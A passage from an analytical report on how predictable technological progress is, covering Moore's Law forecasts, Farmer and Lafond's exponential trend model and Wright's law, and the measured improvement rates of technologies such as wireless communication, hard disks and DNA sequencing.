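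Gwern also argues that chipmaking has become an easy target for a government, though not for a small group such as terrorists. Twenty companies could manufacture at 130 nanometres, but only five could at 20 to 22 nanometres. A 2017 estimate put the cost of a 5-nanometre plant at $14 billion to $18 billion, and TSMC's plant for a process due in 2028 will cost over $32 billion. If governments closed such plants, people would still know how to make chips, but small workshops could produce only tiny numbers at very high prices. If governments stopped the research but left the factories open, costs would fall somewhat further before progress ended.

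The obvious objection is that companies would respond by building smaller factories in more places. Gwern replies that chipmakers concentrate production because large factories are much cheaper per chip, so spreading it out would slow progress. This is a good reply, but the case for fragility also requires every government with a chip industry to cooperate, because a country that refused could take over the market. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, but it aims to hold back one country while others continue, so the restrictions don't test whether the whole trend could be stopped.

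Rulers have sometimes wanted to give up a technology and had the power to do it, as when Ming China ended its great sea voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. But almost everyone with power over chipmaking wanted it to advance. Chipmakers tried to make denser chips whether they were following a roadmap, ahead of it or behind it, and customers and governments paid them to keep trying. This history can show that more money or better coordination changed the speed of progress, but it can't show whether the direction was inevitable, because the major producers never wanted to stop.

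## How far ahead such trends can be predicted

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend without knowing its causes. They can estimate how many years ahead this works from the size of the errors people made when they extrapolated such trends before knowing the outcome.

### Moore's Law as a forecast

Moore's revised forecast of 1975 predicted the right growth rate, but partly for the wrong reason. He expected charge-coupled memories to use up the last gains from clever layouts, and growth to slow around 1980. Those memories failed because they were too sensitive to natural background radiation, so the last gains never came and growth slowed almost immediately.

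By the late 1970s the number of components on a chip was doubling about every two years, as Moore had said, but chips had fewer components than he had predicted. From 1975 to 1980, doubling every year would have multiplied the number by 32, and doubling every two years would have multiplied it by 5.7. The ratio between these is also about 5.7, which is roughly the most that Moore's forecast could have been too high by, since he expected the slowdown to be complete by 1980. Later growth at the predicted rate does not close such a gap, so a forecaster who is right about the rate can still be wrong about the number of components for decades.

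Moore also knew more than his graph showed. He said he heard of industry developments a year or two before most people, and in 1975 he knew which memory chips were about to appear. His success is therefore partly evidence that inside knowledge helps prediction, as well as evidence that extending a trend line works.

Moore's selective 1975 graph, with its gap from 1965 to 1968, also reached a much wider audience in 1977, when his Intel co-founder, Robert Noyce, used it in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had labelled it as showing "complex integrated circuits", but the label in *Science* referred only to circuit complexity, so readers could easily take the graph for a record of chips in general.

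The record from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s is better. Across 43 DRAM chips from those years, the number of transistors per square millimetre grew by about 31% a year, and an exponential curve accounts for 76% of the variation. People usually describe this growth as a doubling every 26 months, which only roughly matches the 31% figure. A year-on-year increase of 31% gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln 1.31 = 2.57 years, or 31 months, while a continuously compounded rate of 31% gives ln 2 / 0.31 = 2.24 years, or 27 months.

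A good fit is also not a successful forecast, because whoever drew this curve already had the chip data and could choose the slope that fit best. In 1978 a forecaster would have had to choose between the versions of Moore's Law then in use. Over 16 years, doubling every 26 months gives a 167-fold increase, and doubling every 18 months a 1,600-fold increase. Anyone who had applied the 18-month version to memory chips would have overestimated their density by a factor of ten.

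### The roadmap's clock rates

The industry's roadmaps forecast clock rates that turned out to be much too high. Up to the 2000 edition of the international roadmap, planners expected the highest clock rate on a chip to double with each process generation. They expected a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that signals pass through fewer logic gates in each clock cycle.

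The 2001 edition gave reasons why the second source would run out. One was that each additional step adds its own delay, so very short steps gain little. The 2005 edition still projected that clock rates would rise as fast as transistor speed, by about 17% a year until 2022. The planners cut the projected rate to about 8% in 2007 and to 4% by 2011, though they had also changed the measure by then. Over the 15 years from 2007 to 2022, clock rates would grow by a factor of more than 10 at 17% a year, 3.2 at 8% and 1.8 at 4%.

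The 2007 edition was also the first to list limits on chip power as a reason for the slowdown. Engineers had known since 1974 that Dennard's rule would eventually run into problems, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around them.

But the roadmaps described these numbers as targets and noted that there was no known way to meet some of them. A company may reasonably aim for something it has only a one-in-four chance of achieving, if success would pay well and failure would cost little. A forecaster who predicted the same thing would usually be wrong. The missed clock rates therefore don't prove that the planners were bad at forecasting. For the same reason, the planners deserve no particular blame for scheduling smaller transistors years later than chipmakers delivered them.

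When a researcher asked several industry insiders whether the roadmaps' numbers before 2007 had been failed predictions or ambitious targets, only Dennard addressed the question. He said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts" and that betting against Moore's Law had often been a losing game. If even Dennard couldn't tell the predictions from the targets afterwards, the roadmaps are a poor way to measure how predictable progress in chips was.

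### A model that includes its own error

A better test applies a fixed rule to many technologies, leaving the forecaster no choices. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this with a rule for costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* They call the rule Moore's law, but it applies to any technology, so this report uses the clearer name "exponential trend model".

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. The simplest version of the model is

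y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. A technology with a large K has an irregular trend. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

Shocks in this model are permanent, because each year's cost starts from the previous year's. If a shortage makes a product 10% more expensive than expected, all later forecasts rise by 10% too. The older method fits a straight line to all the data and treats deviations as temporary, so it predicts that next year's cost will be back near the line. Moore's 1975 error looks more like a permanent shock, because growth continued from a lower level after the charge-coupled memories failed.

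Shocks also tend to last for more than one year, so Farmer and Lafond let part of each one carry over:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1).

In this version, v(t) is the new shock in year t, and θ is the share of last year's shock that also affects this year's change. When θ = 0, the model reduces to the simple one. K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

To make a forecast, take the latest cost and continue at the average past rate. If there are m yearly changes in the data, the estimated drift is the total change in the logarithm divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last points. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y plus τ times this estimate. With θ = 0, and a reasonably good estimate of K, the variance of the error is

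K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock, and their variances add up, so this part of the typical error grows only with the square root of time. The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by τ after τ years, which gives a variance of K² × τ²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift matters more.

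When shocks carry over, the variance becomes

K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

Farmer and Lafond use θ = 0.63 for all technologies. For long forecasts from long records, this roughly doubles the variance and makes the typical error almost 40% larger.

### Transistor costs 5, 10 and 20 years ahead

Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data on the cost of a transistor, which gives 37 yearly changes, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. A drift of −0.50 means the cost is multiplied by e^(−0.5) = 0.61 each year, a fall of 39%.

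A forecast of the cost ten years ahead could be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction. For that forecast, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7. The factor in front of it is 1 + 1.226 + 0.397 = 2.623, so the expression in square brackets is 2.623 × 12.7 − 1.26 = 32.06. Dividing by 1 + θ² = 1.397 gives 22.95, whose square root is 4.79. Multiplying by K gives a standard error of 1.15 in the logarithm of the cost. A range of two standard errors on either side should contain the true value about 95% of the time, and two standard errors correspond to a factor of e^(2 × 1.15), or about 10, in the cost itself.

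| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Standard error of the logarithm | 95% range for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 0.75 | 2.7-fold to 55-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 1.15 | 15-fold to 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 1.81 | 590-fold to 820,000-fold |

These ranges are very wide, even though this is probably the most famous trend in technology. The last row would be of little use to a company planning a product for a particular price in 20 years. But it still rules out many outcomes, because even at its pessimistic end transistors become hundreds of times cheaper.

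Over longer periods, the average rate of progress becomes easier to predict because good and bad years partly cancel out, but the final cost becomes harder to predict. Over five years, the forecast range is a halving of the cost every 10 to 42 months. Over 20 years, it narrows to a halving every 12 to 26 months. It is therefore much safer to forecast that transistors will keep getting cheaper at roughly this rate than to forecast any particular price.

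DRAM had almost the same drift, −0.45 per year, but its K was 0.38. Its five-year forecast is a 9.5-fold fall in cost, with a 95% range from a slight increase to a 100-fold fall. So two products of the same industry, with similar rates of progress, differed a lot in how predictable they were.

Transistor costs were unusually steady for something that improved so quickly. Across all the technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress goes with larger shocks, approximately K = 0.02 − 0.76μ. For the transistor's μ of −0.50, this gives a K of 0.40, far above its actual K of 0.24. With a K of 0.40, the margin of error at 20 years would be a factor of about 420 instead of 37. DRAM is close to the fitted line. A shared schedule could explain the regularity of transistor costs, but so could an average over many independent improvements.

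The formula also gives some idea of how lucky Moore was in 1965, when he used six years of data to forecast ten years ahead. If component counts were as irregular as transistor costs, the standard error of such a forecast would be 1.62, or a factor of five. Moore was wrong by a factor of about two. Roughly a third of such forecasts should be at least that accurate, so his good forecast needs no special explanation.

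### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, among them chemicals, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the remaining 53, they made hindcasts by pretending to be in some past year, estimating the drift and K from the six years of data up to then, and forecasting the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

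The forecast errors grew with time almost exactly as the formula implies. Without carry-over between shocks, the formula gave squared errors, adjusted for how irregular each technology was, that were about half as large as the actual ones. With θ = 0.63, the match was good at nearly all forecast distances. Using more than six years of data also reduced the errors about as much as the formula implies. This suggests that old data remain useful, which they would not if rates of progress changed completely every few years.

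However, Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the errors match. When they estimated θ directly from the costs, the average was only about 0.25, and the value for transistors was 0.19. The larger value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as lasting changes in the rate of progress. With θ = 0.25, the 20-year margin for transistors would be a factor of 25 instead of 37. The larger margin is more cautious and did better in the hindcasts.

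Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, although there were fewer of them to judge by. The real tendency may be stronger, because the analysis left out technologies without significant improvement, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which ones those were. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in the data. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude it. Even experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

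The forecasts also overlap, so they are not fully independent. A series of 38 years allows 528 hindcasts before the 20-year limit is applied, while a series of 13 years allows only 28, so a few long series have a large influence on the results. When Farmer and Lafond gave each technology equal weight, the results were similar. They also simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same overlaps to see how much the errors should vary by chance.

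### Wright's law

Costs may depend on how much people have produced instead of how much time has passed. This is the idea behind Wright's law, which Walden Rhines used to explain the falling cost of switches and which Theodore Wright had noticed with aeroplanes in 1936. If Z is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, then

cost = a × Z^ω,

where a is a constant and ω is negative. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^ω. With ω = −0.32, for instance, a doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things, but the formula would look the same whatever the reason.

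Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six such formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* by making hindcasts for 62 technologies. The formulas included Wright's law, the older version of the exponential trend model with a fixed line, and one that used only the current year's production. This last formula would be right if costs fell simply because large factories make each unit more cheaply. The rest were combinations or variations of these three.

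Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with the exponential trend model close behind. For all the formulas, the square root of the error in the logarithm rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. If that square root started at 0.5, for example, it would reach 1 after 20 years, and the error would grow from 0.25 to 1. Some technologies were easier to forecast than others, and these differences were about ten times as large as those between the formulas.

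A formula that combined time with cumulative production made the worst forecasts. It fitted past data well but then made large and erratic errors, so Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. Its failure shows why a good fit to 43 memory chips is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well. A formula with an extra number to adjust can match chance variations in past data more closely, but it will then project those variations into the future.

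### Why the two laws forecast almost equally well

If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, it doubles at regular intervals. A cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling then also falls by a fixed percentage each year. In logarithms, if cumulative production grows at a rate r, Wright's law gives a yearly drift of

μ = ω × r.

For transistors, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω = −0.849 (the change in log cost per unit increase in log cumulative production) and r = 0.582 (the yearly increase in log cumulative production). Their product, −0.494, is close to the drift, or average yearly change in log cost, which was measured directly as −0.498. For DRAM, the product is −0.43 and the measured drift is −0.45. Cumulative transistor production doubled about every 14 months, so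 on these data it makes hardly any difference whether transistors became 39% cheaper each year or 44% cheaper with each doubling.

Production itself is much less regular than this, but adding it up hides most of the irregularity. Suppose that a factory has made 1,000 units and expects to make 500 more this year. If it makes only 400, its output for the year is 20% too low, but its cumulative production is 1,400 instead of 1,500, which is only 7% too low. Lafond and colleagues worked out the general case. If production grows at an average rate g, and its yearly growth varies with a standard deviation of s, the growth of cumulative production varies by approximately

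s × √(tanh(g/2)).

The function tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 when g is small. For growth of 10% a year, the formula gives about 0.22 × s, so cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as production. This makes it hard to tell whether a trend follows cumulative production or time.

Lafond and colleagues then made hindcasts with both laws for 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by using actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even so, it did only slightly better. When one law predicted too much progress for a technology, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. An earlier test by Alberth had found Wright's law far better, but this result agrees with that of Nagy and colleagues.

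For someone who expects production to keep growing as before, the exponential trend model is more convenient because it doesn't require a production forecast. But its success doesn't show why costs fell, since the data would have been nearly the same whether transistors became cheaper through the passage of time alone or through experience in making them.

### What happens when somebody intervenes

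The two laws give different forecasts once production departs from its past trend. Suppose a government pays for enough extra solar panels to add one doubling of cumulative production over ten years. Lafond and colleagues estimate ω for solar panels at −0.38. If Wright's law describes a real cause, panels will be 23% cheaper at the end of the decade than they would have been without the programme. Under the exponential trend model, they will cost the same with or without it.

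A slowdown in demand makes a similar difference. If the growth rate of cumulative transistor production had halved, Wright's law would have predicted a yearly fall in cost of 22% instead of 39%. The exponential trend model would still have forecast 39%, at least until new data changed the estimate of the drift.

Which law is right about this depends on what causes costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that. Cheaper products sell better, so some of the correlation must come from lower costs raising production. Companies that expect high sales may also spend more on research, in which case the research would lower the cost, not the production. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others that suggests costs fall with time rather than experience, because costs in some fields kept falling exponentially while experience, which that work measured by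 patents, did not grow exponentially.

In the Second World War, governments ordered more weapons because they needed them to fight, not because weapons had become cheaper, so the period offers a better test of whether producing more lowers prices than ordinary markets do. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of that period which found that additional demand lowered prices, as Wright's law implies, but that an overall exponential trend had roughly the same predictive power. The study therefore supports a causal role for production but doesn't show that production explains most of the progress.

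### Newer forecasts for solar and wind power

In some of the newest work on such forecasts, Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the choice between the two laws an open question. They expect the laws' forecasts to diverge soon for renewable energy. If solar and wind power kept growing at their present exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. The exponential trend model gives a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, with plausible assumptions about slower growth, gives $12 to $15. Even this difference is small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

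A reliable trend can mislead if it covers only part of a product. Since 1990 solar panels have become about 12% cheaper each year, and so has the rest of a solar installation, such as wiring, permits and labour. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing them has not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up.

Suppose a turbine and its installation each cost $50 at first, and only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year. The total cost falls by 2% in the first year. After 20 years the turbine costs $22 and the total is $72, but the total is then falling by only 1.2% a year, and it can never go below $50. For this reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour for wind power. A forecaster who looked at the parts could expect the slowdown before it began, which would not be possible by extrapolating the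 total cost alone.

Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have usually stayed within the 95% ranges of forecasts made with the 2015 method. These were real forecasts, not just hindcasts, although Farmer helped to develop the method. In their new tests, they trained their model on five-year periods and checked how well it forecast the difference between each country's installation costs and the world average. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They did not retest the worldwide trends in this way because they would have learned very little from two short series.

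### Technologies that never had a trend

All these tests use technologies that somebody thought worth measuring for years. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, and others come from articles written to show how experience lowers costs. For this reason, Lafond and colleagues warn that the sample is strongly biased.

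Even Moore expected charge-coupled memory to succeed, but it left no long record of falling costs to include in a database. The hindcasts leave out inventions like this, so they can show how well an established trend predicts its own continuation, but not how often a promising invention develops a trend.

Forecasts of new inventions appear to do much worse. *Technology Review*, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regularly names technologies it expects to become breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges these forecasts poor. The article suggests paying more attention to products whose components are already improving quickly. Computers, for example, improved because chips did. Forecasts limited to such products would be more reliable because they would follow an existing trend, but they would miss whatever is completely new.

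The tests also concern costs, not the number of components on a chip, so they don't cover Moore's Law in the strict sense, although two of the 53 technologies, transistors and DRAM, come close. The three sets of hindcasts date from 2013 to 2017, so they include little of the recent slowdown in chipmaking.

### Physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when the performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI, will level off, which extending the past trend can't do. Unlike a model based only on past costs, it includes a physical limit by assuming that transistors can't shrink any further once they are about the size of a single silicon atom. On this assumption, the performance of GPUs built from today's kind of transistor levels off between 2027 and 2035, at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations a second with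 ordinary 32-bit numbers.

But forecasts based on physical limits can also fail. In the late 1970s the industry expected photolithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies spent heavily on replacements. Engineers improved photolithography instead, and chipmakers still use it. The physical argument is often correct for one design or process, but the trend continues with another. Epoch AI's forecast has the same limitation because it covers only one type of transistor.

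Trends also don't always end when they reach an obstacle. In *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a blogger revisited their earlier claim that hardware trends stop suddenly and for physical reasons. DRAM cells did suddenly start shrinking much more slowly, but they continued to shrink fairly steadily. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, had stopped shrinking, but the blogger thought it was too early to say whether this would last.

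The exponential trend model can't predict such a change, but its forecast ranges are wide enough to include many such changes. If transistor density doubles every three years instead of every two, it grows 10-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold. The natural logarithms of these two factors differ by 1.15, which is one standard error for a ten-year forecast if density grows as irregularly as the cost of a transistor falls. After 20 years, the slower path would still be well inside the 95% range.

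This makes the model hard to refute, but it also makes a change in the trend slow to detect. A chipmaker can't wait decades for clear statistics. To notice a slowdown early, it has to look at causes, such as how much heat a chip gives off or whether its suppliers' next machine works.

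## How fast other technologies have improved

Researchers have measured several technologies that improved faster than chips did. A single one is enough to refute the strongest claim about a maximum pace, which is that no technology can improve faster than chips did. However, some of these technologies count as faster only because of the measure chosen, and others kept up their pace for just a few years.

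### Measured rates for 30 technologies

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, began collecting rates of improvement in 2003 because, as he told MIT News, many things "weren't going as fast as Moore's Law". *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports the results. For each technology, Magee's group plotted the logarithm of the performance of record-breaking products against time and measured the slope, K, which is a logarithmic rate like the ones Nordhaus reported for falling costs. For the number of transistors on a processor, K is 0.363, which means growth of 44% a year (e^0.363 − 1) and a doubling every 23 months, close to Moore's rate of 1975.

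Six of the other 29 technologies improved faster than processors. The table shows these six and some of the slower ones. The last column gives an estimate from patents, explained below.

| Technology | Measure of performance | Years of data | Measured growth per year | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | Data rate × distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 92% | 45% |
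| Wireless communication | Data rate | 1970–2009 | 66% | 53% |
| MRI scanners | Resolution, per second and per dollar | 1980–2006 | 61% | 41% |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 54% | 57% |
| 3D printing | Combination of five quantities | 1991–2006 | 46% | 68% |
| CT scanners | Resolution, per unit of scan time | 1971–2006 | 44.3% | 25% |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 43.8% | 55% |
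| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 39% | 177% |
| Hard disks | Data per unit of volume | 1970–2003 | 38% | 26% |
| DNA sequencing | Bases read per dollar | 1970–2004 | 34% | 13% |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 10% | 17% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% | 13% |
| Hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 1996–2015 | 1% | 5% |

Wireless communication is probably the best counterexample. Its data rate doubled about every 16 or 17 months for more than 30 years. The measure doesn't include price, so falling profit margins can't explain any of the gain. Some of it may have come from using more radio spectrum, though, rather than from using the same spectrum better.

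Memory chips were also ahead of processors on Kelly's list, and they are the simplest case because both are measured in the same unit. They are an exception, within the chip industry itself, to the claim that the processor trend is the maximum for all technology.

Some of the fast-improving technologies depend on Moore's Law. In The Technium, Kelly reports Andrew Odlyzko telling him that wireless and optical communication could hardly progress for long if transistors stopped improving. A phone can benefit from every improvement in chips and also from improvements in other parts, such as antennas, so it isn't surprising that some products built from chips improved faster than chips.

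Like battery prices, energy density, the measure Kelly relied on, counts against his statement that batteries had not improved exponentially. An exponential curve accounts for 95% of the variation in energy per kilogram, though the growth was slow. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that progress looks exponential almost everywhere across 73 measures of performance in 28 fields, but at widely different rates.

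### Rates estimated from patents

These 30 technologies account for less than 15% of US patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) covers 97% of US patents, sorted into 1,757 domains. A domain is a set of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles, so batteries and flywheels are separate domains although both store energy. The paper estimates that domains improve by 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and that 201 of them, about 11%, improve faster than chips.

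The estimates come from the way patents cite each other, because nobody measured the performance of most of these technologies. If patent A cites patent B, and B cites C, a chain of citations leads from A back to C through B. A patent is central if many such chains pass through it. For example, a patent with chains leading back to 30 earlier patents and forward to 200 later ones connects 30 × 200 = 6,000 pairs of earlier and later patents, while one with 5 earlier and 10 later patents connects only 50.

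The method gives a domain a high estimate if its patents cite central patents, on the theory that a field should improve quickly if it can build on inventions that many other lines of work also use and develop. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so the method compares each patent's centrality with what it would be in 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the citation network. It then ranks the patent against others filed in the same year and converts the domain's average rank into an estimated rate of improvement.

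The evidence for this method comes from 30 technologies whose improvement rates have been measured. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in those rates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reports that an earlier formula by Benson and Magee accounted for 76% across 28 technologies. But centrality was the most reliable predictor in cross-validation, where researchers fit a formula to a random part of the data and test it on the rest.

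A formula that explains 64% of the variance can still be far off for a particular technology. The table shows two large errors. The method estimates 177% a year for electronic computation, which improved by 39%, and 13% for DNA sequencing, which improved by 34%. It also estimates that six technologies besides processors improved faster than the measured processor rate, and four of them did. The method is useful for finding technologies that might have improved faster than chips, but it doesn't prove that any particular one did.

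The highest estimates are the most doubtful. The percentages are values of K, so 228.8% means K = 2.288, or almost a tenfold improvement every year. After a decade, performance would be nearly nine billion times better. The fastest technology in the test had K = 0.651, so the top estimates are far outside the range where the method has been useful so far. The formula also has a maximum output, because a rank can't be higher than first place, so its largest estimate can't show where the real maximum is, or whether there is one.

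Most of the domains with high estimates are in software, where there are few measured rates to check them against. Singh says in MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured rates of improvement in software over long periods. Of the 30 measured technologies, electronic computation is the closest to software, and the method overestimated its K by a factor of three. That error is a reason not to use the software estimates as counterexamples, though one error doesn't show that they are all too high.

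The published version of the study gives a range of 2% to 216% a year, and its fastest domain is a different one, systems for exchanging information through several channels. The preprint's figure for the slowest domain also varies slightly, and is 1.5% in the conclusion. The broad pattern seems more reliable than the figure for the fastest domain. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year, and most of those that improve faster than chips are based on software and algorithms.

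MIT News gives two rates of improvement for chips, 36.5% in a caption and 42% in a remark by Magee. They probably describe nearly the same pace, because a K of 0.365 is growth of 44% a year. Singh, Triulzi and Magee have a commercial interest in the method's success, because they founded a company to develop it and applied for a patent on it.

### Hard disks

The density of disk storage grew more slowly than Moore's Law for more than three decades, then faster for roughly a decade. Kelly reports in The Technium that the density of IBM's disks grew by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991, doubling every 37 months. IBM could keep to this comfortable pace because it owned the patents. In the early 1980s, competitors began to sell smaller disks, which stored data less densely but were improving faster. In 1990 IBM set a new target of 60% a year. Its competitors sped up in response, and from the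 late 1990s the industry's density grew by over 100% a year.

The measured disk series supports the overall picture but suggests Kelly's rates may be a little high. If growth passed 100% in 1997, Kelly's figures average 43% a year from 1970 to 2003, or 48% from 1976. Triulzi and Magee measured 38%. They measured data per unit of volume and Kelly used data per unit of area, so their rates need not agree exactly. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 20 gigabytes early the next year (MIT Technology Review, 2004). That fits a doubling every year, though two versions of one music player are weak evidence.

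The gain was technical, because density is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what a disk costs. Profit margins still mattered, because IBM apparently improved its disks more slowly than it could have while nobody forced it to hurry. Kelly doesn't say what IBM's engineers changed after 1990, so it is hard to know how much of the acceleration came from the new target rather than from new technology.

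Better chips don't seem to have caused the acceleration. Mark Kryder told Kelly that the two trends were not directly related, since disks and chips rely on different physics and manufacturing methods.

### Communication prices

Kelly's figures for communication come from Larry Roberts, the chief architect of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. From before 1960 until about 1993, the cost of sending a terabit (a trillion bits) halved every 79 months, a fall of 10% a year. After that it halved every 12 months.

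The longer measured series agree fairly well with both rates. Information sent per dollar over electrical lines doubled about every 58 months from 1858 to 1983. The optical figure in the table amounts to a doubling every 13 months. But the optical series starts in 1988, five years before Roberts's turning point, so some of the fast progress may have begun in optical equipment before customers saw it in prices.

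Kelly credits deregulation, which he dates to a US telecommunications act of 1993, but Congress passed that act in 1996. If prices began to fall faster around 1993, the act can't have started the acceleration, though earlier competition could have. Roberts also mentions two technical causes. Companies had laid optical fibre, and they had learned to send many colours of light through one fibre at once, each carrying its own data.

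Some of the fall probably came from shrinking profit margins, since Roberts was describing market prices and companies with little competition can charge far more than their costs. But even on the extreme assumption that 90% of the 1993 price was profit, and that competition removed all of it within ten years, this would make the price only ten times lower. Halving every year for ten years makes it 1,024 times lower, so improvements in technology would still have had to cut costs about 100-fold, or by half every 18 months, which is faster than Moore's 1975 rate. Prices can also drop below cost for a while if companies lay more fibre than their customers need, and this would not be visible from prices alone.

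### DNA sequencing

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has recorded what it costs its sequencing centres to read DNA. Its figures measure progress better than market prices do, because they add up what the centres spend on labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the cost of a machine spread over three years. They therefore exclude the centres' own profit margins, but a price cut by a supplier of machines or chemicals would still show up as progress. The figures leave out the cost of developing the technology and most of the cost of analysing the results.

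Reading a human genome cost over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, which uses the institute's data. That is a 180,000-fold fall, or a halving every 14 months. Doubling every two years over the same period gives a factor of about 1,300. (DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts the Moore's Law equivalent at only 100-fold, which can't be right, since ten doublings make 1,024.)

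DNA sequencing gained most of its lead over Moore's Law in four years. *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*, by Complete Genomics, a company that sells sequencing machines, points out that the cost fell about 1,000-fold between 2007 and 2011, halving roughly every five months. Over the other 17 years or so, the cost fell 180-fold, halving about every 27 months, which is slightly slower than Moore's Law.

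The fast period began when the centres changed machines. The institute's data up to October 2007 are for an older method, and those from January 2008 are for machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. The cost per genome fell from about $3 million to $750,000 between January and October 2008. This technical gain was more like the replacement of mechanical calculators by electronic ones than the steady shrinking of transistors. Rob Carlson told Kelly that costs had fallen mostly because of new methods, reading in parallel and cheaper chemicals, so better computers were not the main reason.

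The new machines also did a somewhat easier job. The institute's figures since 2008 are for sequencing a human genome when researchers already have another to compare it with. Without one, they would have to read the DNA more times.

Nobody could have predicted the jump in DNA sequencing from the earlier trend. The series that Triulzi and Magee used, which ends in 2004, shows sequencing improving more slowly than chips, and the rate estimated from patents was even lower.

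### Why the unit matters

Suppose that a technology's performance is y = e^(Kt). Someone who reports y² instead gets

y² = e^(2Kt),

which grows at twice the logarithmic rate and doubles in half the time. The technology is the same in both cases.

When the density of transistors grows by 41% a year, the number along one edge of a chip of a given size grows by only 19%, because density is proportional to the square of that number. Similarly, when disk makers doubled the data per unit of area each year, the data per unit of length grew by about 41% a year in each direction, if they shrank the length and width of each bit equally.

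Multiplying different quantities has the same effect. The measure for 3D printing is

(speed × build volume) / (layer thickness × machine size × cost).

One measure that combines five quantities improved slightly faster than the number of transistors on a processor, but if all five contributed equally, each improved by only about 8% a year. The measure for MRI scanners combines resolution, time and cost, which improved by an average of 17% a year each. The three quantities in the measure for optical communication averaged 24%. Six technologies improved faster than processors, but only wireless communication and memory chips did so on measures that don't combine several quantities.

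Combined measures can still be useful, though. A scanner that is twice as fast and costs half as much lets a hospital scan four times as many patients on the same budget. The number of transistors on a chip is also a combined measure, the product of the chip's area and its transistor density. The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison, so the question of which technology improves fastest has no single answer.

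Two sensible units can give different rates of improvement for the same technology, as they do for DNA sequencing. Older machines had to read a genome six times over for a reliable result, while some newer ones, which read shorter pieces, had to read it 30 times over. Each genome therefore took five times as much raw data, so the cost of raw data fell five times as far as the cost of a genome. Someone studying the machines might prefer to measure the cost of raw data, but a doctor who needs a patient's genome will care about the cost of the genome.

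Magee and his colleagues' company responds to this problem in *Why do technology improvement rates matter?* by claiming that different measures of performance within one technology improve at similar rates. This may be roughly true of the measures engineers normally use, but it can't be true in general, because the square of a growing measure grows faster than the measure itself.

### Smil's warning

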